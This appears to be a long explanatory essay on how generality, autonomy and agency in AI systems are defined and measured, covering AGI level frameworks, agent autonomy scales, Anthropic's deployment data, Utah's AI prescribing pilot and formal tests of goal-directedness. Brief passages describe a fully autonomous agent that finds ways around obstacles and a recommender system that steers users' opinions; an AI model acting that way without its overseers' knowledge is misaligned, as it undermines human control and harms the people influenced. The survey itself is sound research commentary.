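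Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. To get a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. The same model can also get a separate rating for a narrower set of tasks. In 2023 they considered the leading language models Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging overall. They rate autonomy on a separate scale.

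The grid develops performance in more detail than generality, which has only two values. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to test, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do everything either. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks. They treat physical tasks as optional but insist on what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.

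A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), partly supplies the list by dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

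Under their protocol, evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile with ten entries. So far the framework is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they say good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are largely missing.

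The two frameworks also use different groups of people for comparison. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's translations from Finnish with those of people who know Finnish. In most countries, few adults know Finnish, so a mediocre translation program could outperform nearly everyone in a sample of ordinary adults and still fall below the median for skilled translators.

Testers must also decide whether to allow tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its tools, because that is what people will use and outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. But if a system can search the web during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only how well it searches. The people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

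Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, have put numbers on real models. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of research with intelligence tests. It has ten domains, and each is worth 10% of the total:

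| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

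Both models are now old, but the table is still useful for trying out thresholds. GPT-5 earned at least 30% of the available marks in nine domains, at least 50% in five and at least 90% in three. For GPT-4 the counts are five, two and none. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no threshold could make GPT-4 count as more general. The total also ranks the two models correctly, but for the same reason it would do so however the domains were weighted.

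The zero for storing new long-term memories is more of a problem. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system which can't retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean. Because the weights are equal, a high score in speed can make up for the zero in memory. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. That seems too harsh for a model that could do so much, though it does make the gap obvious.

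Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point. They warn that a system could score 90% in total and still have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also say that strengths can hide weaknesses. For example, a model that can hold a very long text in working memory can reread its notes instead of remembering them, but they expect this to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

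Researchers who start from the same theory of human abilities still disagree about what to count. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the marks to speed, which Burnell and colleagues leave out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch, whereas *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensory and motor ability half of the generality score, so a system with no body and full marks for everything else would get 0.5. These weightings reflect different ideas of what a general system is for, and none of them follows from the theory. Someone who wants to automate warehouses may reasonably prefer the last one.

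### Learning tasks that nobody listed

Fixing a list of tasks in advance prevents anyone from later dropping those that a favoured system fails. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, means covering many domains and does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a developer can produce skill at any known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying more training data. The extreme case is a program that stores a huge table of situations and good actions, and responds to anything new by looking up the nearest match. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game. A developer could do the same for every game on a list, and the number of tasks passed would keep rising, but the program would still be useless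 at a game that wasn't on the list.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its initial knowledge, its experience and how different the new situations are from those it has met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

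Chollet's definition can give a very different result from a count of tasks. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can't yet do much, is as intelligent as an adult. The adult passes far more tasks at any threshold, but the child might score higher on Chollet's definition.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring every system on one absolute scale. People seem general to us because we look mostly at tasks that people can do. They are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and scores on such tests go together, but no person is fit for conditions like those on the surface of Venus. He concludes that it makes sense to call a system general only over a stated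 scope, and proposes human tasks as the most useful one.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

It is also unclear what to measure in a language model. In Chollet's formal account, the intelligent system is the process that learns, and a finished network that plays a game is only its output, a "skill program". A strict reading would credit the training process with a language model's abilities. But a model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, and evaluators can measure how many examples it needs.

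I think it is clearest to treat coverage and learning as different properties.

A company that already knows which tasks it wants done can count how many of them a system can do, but it has more reason to care how quickly the system learns if it expects its work to change.

### Narrow experts and uneven generalists

As Chollet explains, a program can win at chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without the general abilities that people can use to learn the game. Good human players rely on planning, memory and several kinds of learning, and in the 1970s many researchers expected that a chess machine would need these too. Developers who aim at a single task will take whatever shortcut works, and such shortcuts rarely help with other tasks.

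AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the standard example of a narrow system. As of 2019, Chollet knew of no use for it or its successor AlphaZero outside board games. A system can be even narrower than the name of its task suggests. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice, but it could play only a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

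Narrow systems can still be extremely useful. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this task. Google DeepMind has also built a model that forecasts hurricanes, but neither system can summarise a news article.

General models have begun to do some of this specialist work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described language models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to their targets in the laboratory, or 10.9%. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model, reported 19%, though in a different experiment. GPT-6.2 did only part of the work, since OpenAI also used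 specialist models to supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

The order was different on a computer benchmark for building proteins around a given structural piece, where OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, RFdiffusion 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 slightly less often than RFdiffusion. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), adds that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at fitting small molecules to proteins, against 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L. But OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does, and memorised data may have helped on some of the benchmarks. So a general model can now beat some specialists in their own field, but protein design covers too many different tasks to say simply that it has overtaken them.

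Researchers call such a profile "jagged", and OpenAI has found one in its own laboratory. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If the threshold for being able to do a task is a 50% success rate, the agents can check training runs but can't do complex inference coding. A laboratory that relied on the overall 46% figure would probably supervise the checks too closely and the inference coding not closely enough.

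## Autonomy: operating without people

The same AI system can have different amounts of autonomy for different jobs. For example, a laboratory might let its coding agents check training runs overnight but have an engineer review all the inference code they write. Operating without human involvement is only one of at least four meanings of "autonomy", so two people who disagree about whether a system is autonomous may be using different meanings.

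### Running alone, coping alone and choosing goals

A system runs alone when nobody steers it, approves its actions or checks its work while it operates. Its owner can make it run alone by no longer supervising it. To cope alone, the system must also do the task acceptably without help, including when something unexpected happens.

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Wheeler recounts the investigators' preliminary findings in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI. The software detected the woman six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had left the car without automatic emergency braking because its engineers feared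 that false alarms would make it behave erratically. Although the car was largely driving itself, only the safety driver could have stopped it.

Wheeler mainly distinguishes systems to which people hand over some control from systems that generate their own goals. A self-driving car sets its speed and lane, but a passenger chooses the destination. For Wheeler, a fully autonomous machine would have to form its own plan for its life and revise that plan based on experience. Asking whether a machine meets this requirement is close to asking whether it wants anything.

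Russell and Norvig tie autonomy to learning from experience because behaviour that relies on a designer's built-in assumptions works only while those assumptions hold. One of their examples is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and makes the movements of plugging the nest without it.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose analysis Wheeler builds on, also counts learning as one aspect of autonomy. Two agents with the same design but different histories may respond differently to the same situation, which gives each a kind of individuality. Her other two aspects are how far the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour emerge by self-organisation rather than outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Each aspect is a matter of degree, and an agent can have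 much of one and little of another.

Language models are hard to place on Russell and Norvig's scale. Almost everything a model does comes from patterns it learned from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. But the developer chose the data, and a released model with fixed parameters keeps nothing from its work unless a scaffold stores it. The model is highly autonomous if its training counts as its own experience, and much less so if only what happens after release counts.

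A few rough judgements show how the four meanings separate:

| | Runs alone | Copes alone | Sets its own goals | Relies on what it has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, at one simple task | No | No |
| Uber's test car in 2018 | Largely, with a safety driver on board | No | No | Partly |
| Coding agent that needs approval for every command | No | Often | No | Yes, from training |
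| Trainee doctor | No | Often | Yes | Yes |

### Levels for cars and levels for agents

The best-known scale of autonomy is a car industry standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It divides driving automation into six levels, mainly according to what the car does and what remains for the driver. The standard discourages the word "autonomous", partly because in law autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced car follows its user's commands. The manufacturer's design intent determines the level, so a feature designed for Level 4 remains at that level even if it drives badly.

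Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by performance and generality on a grid, and rate autonomy on a separate scale. The scale has six levels, each named after the AI's role. They pair these with the levels of capability that "unlock" them. Full autonomy, for example, becomes likely only with general systems at the top two levels of performance. People can still choose less autonomy than a system's capability allows. Even with a perfect self-driving car available, a person might drive an ordinary one to learn, to take a driving test or for pleasure.

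*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designs it to operate without user involvement. It names its levels after the user's role.

| Level | Driving automation | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | No AI | |
| 1 | The car controls steering or speed | Tool | Operator |
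| 2 | The car controls both while the driver watches the road | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | The car drives under certain conditions, and the driver takes over on request | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | The car drives under certain conditions and needs nobody to take over | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | The car drives wherever and whenever a person could | Agent | Observer |

The rows don't correspond exactly. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI system that someone calls on for help, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent consults. The driving levels also measure generality as well as human involvement. Nobody has to take over at Level 4 or Level 5, but a Level 5 car can handle a wider range of roads and weather.

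### One agent at all five levels

Feng and colleagues follow an imaginary agent through their five levels. At every level, the agent has the same model, the same tools (screen control, a web browser, code execution and document writing) and the same computer, which it shares with the user. The user also makes the same request each time, asking how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

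When the user is an operator, they plan and direct the research. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when they click a button, and offers to complete lines of code.

A user acting as a collaborator edits the agent's draft plan and divides up the work, perhaps giving the agent the reports to read and keeping the data analysis. The two work in parallel. If the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The user can also take over the agent's share at any point, for instance if the agent starts inventing references.

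A user acting as a consultant can no longer take over or edit the agent's work directly. The agent plans and carries out the research, and asks the user along the way which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step.

A user acting as an approver hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. The agent may ask for a password, or propose a report in bullet points for the user to accept or reject. If the user were a consultant instead, the agent would ask what kind of report they wanted.

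An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't intervene in any other way. When this version of the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it.

The developer moves between these versions by changing the interface and the rules for when the agent stops. Autonomy is therefore partly a design choice, and two products built on the same model can have very different levels of it. But this thought experiment shows only that a developer could build all five versions, and the observer might get a much worse report than the collaborator.

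Feng and colleagues' scale differs from the ordinary idea of working without people because it allows the user to be another AI system. An agent that consults a second agent before every step has little autonomy on this scale, even if no person is involved.

### Autonomy without intelligence

A machine doesn't need intelligence to operate without people. James Watt's governor used a pair of spinning weights to keep a steam engine at a steady speed, and a thermostat similarly regulates the temperature of a room.

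SQL Slammer, a computer worm that appeared in January 2003, was 376 bytes long. An infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses, and any vulnerable database server that received one began doing the same. The worm reached most of the world's vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them, within about ten minutes and without anyone directing it. A flaw in its random number generator kept many copies from ever trying large parts of the internet, and no copy could detect or correct the flaw.

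The Slammer worm was more independent of people than a thermostat in one respect, because it had no off-switch that worked everywhere. Administrators had to block its traffic and repair the infected machines. An owner can unplug a thermostat, and even the observer in Feng and colleagues' framework has an off-switch.

Feng and colleagues describe a harmless agent, built from current technology, whose only tool is a calculator. It can run continuously in the background of an application and process large numbers of sums without supervision. They say it has more autonomy and less agency than an agent that has many tools but often asks for feedback. By agency they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which a short list of tools restricts. This definition is closer to how much an agent can change than to how far its behaviour is organised around an outcome, but the example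 shows the difference between autonomy and agency in either sense.

### Writing most of the code without working alone

Google shows the opposite combination. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers review it. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people remain involved even where AI has begun to automate parts of that research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

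The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of code and the other is a share of changes. An engineer who describes a change, rejects the model's first attempt and asks for a second has steered the work without writing any code. So we can't infer how much code AI writes unattended from how much it writes in total.

The 88% figure doesn't show why people were involved, either. Some of those changes would probably have failed without help because the models could not yet do them alone. In others, a person may have been involved because that is how the team works. Only these would be clear cases of a system that was capable of the whole job but lacked the autonomy to do it.

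Google DeepMind gives its agents more freedom in other work. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents now control a share of the laboratory's computing budget. They choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model, and people can see their reasoning. DeepMind has not disclosed the size of the agents' share.

### A prescriber whose supervision loosens

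In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which the level of human involvement changes on a schedule. An AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, at prices starting from $4.99 a month. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

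| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| From then on | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI may have the same model, list of drugs and error rate when it treats the 101st patient as when it treated the 100th. But its autonomy has risen, because it now prescribes before a physician has looked at the case.

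The first hundred cases give people evidence about the system, even if they don't change it. If physicians approve nearly all its prescriptions, the company and the state have better grounds for letting it continue without prior approval. But a rare error may still not appear in a hundred cases. A system that makes a serious mistake in one case out of fifty has about a 13% chance of getting through a hundred without one, so that error rate would remain reasonably plausible even if all hundred went well.

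The permission is also narrow. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the service's launch and relaxes the rules only for the service described in the company's proposal. It is expressly not a state endorsement. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the acne service is one of three new pilots, and the other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

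The pilot also shows a problem with defining autonomy by the user's involvement. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in Utah is the patient. The patient does the same things at every stage, while physicians go from approving everything to checking a sample. A scale based only on the patient's involvement would show no change. A rating of autonomy therefore has to account for everyone who supervises the system, including people the user never meets.

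### How long people let an agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much autonomy people actually give agents. It treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed.

They used two sources of data. The first was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions. They measured the length of each turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. They could see the context of each of these actions but could not link separate requests into sessions. A Claude model rated the actions for risk and autonomy on scales from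 1 to 10 and judged whether a person was involved.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, but it partly reversed from mid-January.

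More experienced users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic explains that a new user who approves each action in advance has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

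This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from which users kept using the agent. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Claude Code also requires manual approval by default, and some users may have taken a while to find the setting that changes this.

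Approving every action doesn't guarantee close supervision. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, in which a user who has lost interest approves whatever appears on the screen. Such a user may supervise less than one who turns approvals off and watches the work.

The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). The study did not establish whether the agent asked at the right moments.

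In the API data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks showed that the rating model sometimes labeled calls as having a person involved when none was.

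Some of the highest scores for autonomy went to very simple work. Routine checks that a computer system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records scored only 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk.

The study covers one company's models, and its evidence about whole sessions comes from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The API sample gives extra weight to jobs that take many tool calls. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone at the customer's end reviewed the results later, or whether an action was real or part of a test. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying records. The data end in early 2026, before the current models existed.

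### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One argument for this is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If capability alone determined how long people let the agent run, the length should have jumped with each new model.

A smooth curve is only moderate evidence against such jumps, because the figures are seven-day averages, which spread out any sudden change, and users may take time to find out what a new model can do. The decline in the longest turns from mid-January is more informative, because there is no sign that the models had become worse. Anthropic suggests that these turns got shorter because the number of users doubled and people returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more tightly defined tasks at work. If so, the length of a turn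 depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

That supports treating autonomy and capability as separate, but it doesn't show that much safe autonomy is going unused, because a long turn isn't necessarily successful. When people interrupted Claude Code, 17% of the time it was because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. To demonstrate an overhang directly, researchers would have to let agents run for longer than people normally allow and check the results.

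The study has success data only from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have been supervising more than they needed to. The data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that they intervened less because the agent had improved, in which case greater capability led to greater autonomy.

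Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that task length and running time are not directly comparable. The estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, which limits its use as a measure of how much autonomy a model can handle, because few people would leave an agent unsupervised on work they needed if it failed half the time. In METR's logistic curve with $b=1$, a five-hour horizon at 50% reliability becomes about 33 minutes at 90% and 3 minutes at 99%. The real slope may differ, but an overhang that looks large at a 50% success rate may not exist for someone who can't tolerate many failures.

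A developer can choose to let an agent run without people, but can't make it handle the work alone just by changing the settings. This is the main limit on treating autonomy as a design choice. Feng and colleagues themselves note that simple errors can compound when nobody intervenes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch an error before the agent builds on it. Without that person, the agent needs the capability to notice the error itself.

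How capable a system must be to run unattended depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. The calculator agent can safely run unattended because its task is simple. A prescribing system needs to be much more reliable, and Utah's short list of skin treatments limits the harm it can do. Software falls in between, since people can often test and review code before they release it. Anthropic argues that rules should require people to be in a position to intervene, rather than to approve every action. The company sells such agents and benefits from lighter rules, but it also sensibly cautions that occasional intervention may not work as well in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

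Feng and colleagues propose a test for autonomy, called an assisted evaluation, that also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is rated Level 5. Otherwise a standby user helps a little more in each round, first by giving approvals and later by offering advice or sharing the work, until the agent reaches the threshold. How much help it needed determines its rating.

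This procedure measures how well an agent performs without help, but the definition of autonomy it is meant to apply concerns how the developer designed the agent to run. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on its own would be rated Level 5 if the threshold were 70% and lower if it were 95%, though its design is the same. An agent that can do everything alone but is instructed to consult its user at every step could get the same rating as one that never asks, if it continues when the evaluator refuses to answer.

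Feng and colleagues would like independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. These bodies would need to check both how the agent behaves when a user is available and how well it performs without help. Even then, a lower level would not always mean a lower risk. They imagine a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a Level 4 agent that fails a test of the same ability because it is waiting for permission. If the Level 4 agent needs only a single click from the user, the two are about equally risky.

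## Agency: behaviour organised around outcomes

If someone blocks a mouse's usual route to its food, the mouse will probably look for another way round, whereas a marble rolling towards the same spot will stop at the obstacle. Both would have arrived if nobody had interfered, so how a system responds to a disturbance reveals more about its agency than the outcome alone.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung turns this intuition into a definition of goal-directedness, one of the paper's five dimensions of agency. A system is goal-directed in a minimal sense if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Supposing that a chess program is trying to capture the queen, for example, helps us predict its moves. A pocket calculator isn't goal-directed in this sense. It gives correct answers, but there is no state that it keeps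 returning to, so describing it as aiming at correct sums doesn't help us predict what it will do.

The definition doesn't specify how many situations or disturbances are enough, or how to tell a system that pursues an outcome from one whose fixed reactions happen to produce it. Researchers have proposed several formal tests, and three of the best known give conflicting results even for a thermostat.

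### Explaining behaviour by a goal or by a rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining what a system does. A "device" explanation states which output follows from which input. An "agent" explanation states a goal, from which we can infer the outputs that would achieve it.

Newton's physics explains a falling stone better than a goal does, because it predicts the stone's parabola directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola unexplained. A goal is the better explanation for the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo. The rule the network follows is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. This network can play well without searching ahead, so even a purely reactive system can count as an agent on this approach. A thermostat is borderline, because "start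 heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison with Bayes' rule. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent explanations, averaged over the possible goals, give to the observed behaviour, and let $M_d$ be the same for the device explanations. If the observer starts with even odds, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

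They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it, which allows more than $10^{14}$ different rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. The experimenters moved the triangle themselves and calculated which explanation fitted the path better:

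| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Goes in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | Agent, if agents can change goals | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
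| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because it led to a balloon that was hard to reach, and that difficulty adds more evidence than the detours take away.

For the path that changes direction, the result depends heavily on which explanations the observer considers. If agents have to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

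The random path shows a different limitation, which is that the odds only compare the two explanations with each other. They favoured the device explanation by 12 to 1, but a rule that gave each of the four directions an equal chance would have predicted the path slightly better than either explanation did.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. They argue that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock that happens to block a pipe for an agent, because the rock does what something trying to stop the water would do. Their definition excludes the rock because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

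In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can choose to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three quarters of the time, choosing left gives the 0.7 chance. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch to choosing left once it has learned about the ice, while a clockwork mouse built to set off to the right will keep doing so.

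The mouse has to be able to discover the change, for instance over repeated trials. Otherwise, it may fail to adapt only because it doesn't know about the change.

Experimenters can also find out which outcome the mouse is after by breaking the link between where it ends up and whether it gets cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure for identifying the decisions and goals in a causal model, and they prove it correct under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, which would exclude many clumsy or slow-learning agents.

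Kenton and colleagues' test can reveal aims that nobody wrote down. Some researchers worried that systems that recommend content would push people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. To prevent this, they proposed rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for actual clicks. But engineers commonly build such a model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to the recommendations, the records would differ, and so would the model and the policy trained on it. By this test, the system would therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

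A thermostat fails the test because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

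Language-model agents are harder to classify because their behaviour can change as they work, even though the model's parameters stay fixed. For example, if a coding agent reads that a command now archives files instead of deleting them, it can use the command differently from then on. A researcher could call this a new policy, or the old policy responding to new text.

### Measuring goal-directedness against chance

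*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

To calculate it, a researcher chooses a candidate goal and imagines systems that achieve it to different degrees but are otherwise as random as possible. The researcher picks the one that best predicts the real system's behaviour, and subtracts how well pure chance would have predicted it. For a system that sees its situation before each action, the formula is

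$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $U$ is the goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a number. At step $t$ the system is in situation $s_t$ and chooses action $d_t$ from $n_t$ options. $\pi_\beta$ is the imagined policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the goal. A $\beta$ of zero means acting at random, a large positive value means pursuing the goal consistently, and a negative value means avoiding it. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what the actual system does. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A fair coin toss contains $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

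Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The imagined policy then goes towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

The best prediction is 0.8, which requires $\beta=\ln 2$. Chance would give each direction a probability of 0.5, so

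$$\mathrm{MEG}=0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx-0.50+0.69=0.19$$

The same calculation for other mice gives:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first because a mouse that goes the right way 60% of the time is hard to tell from one that moves at random.

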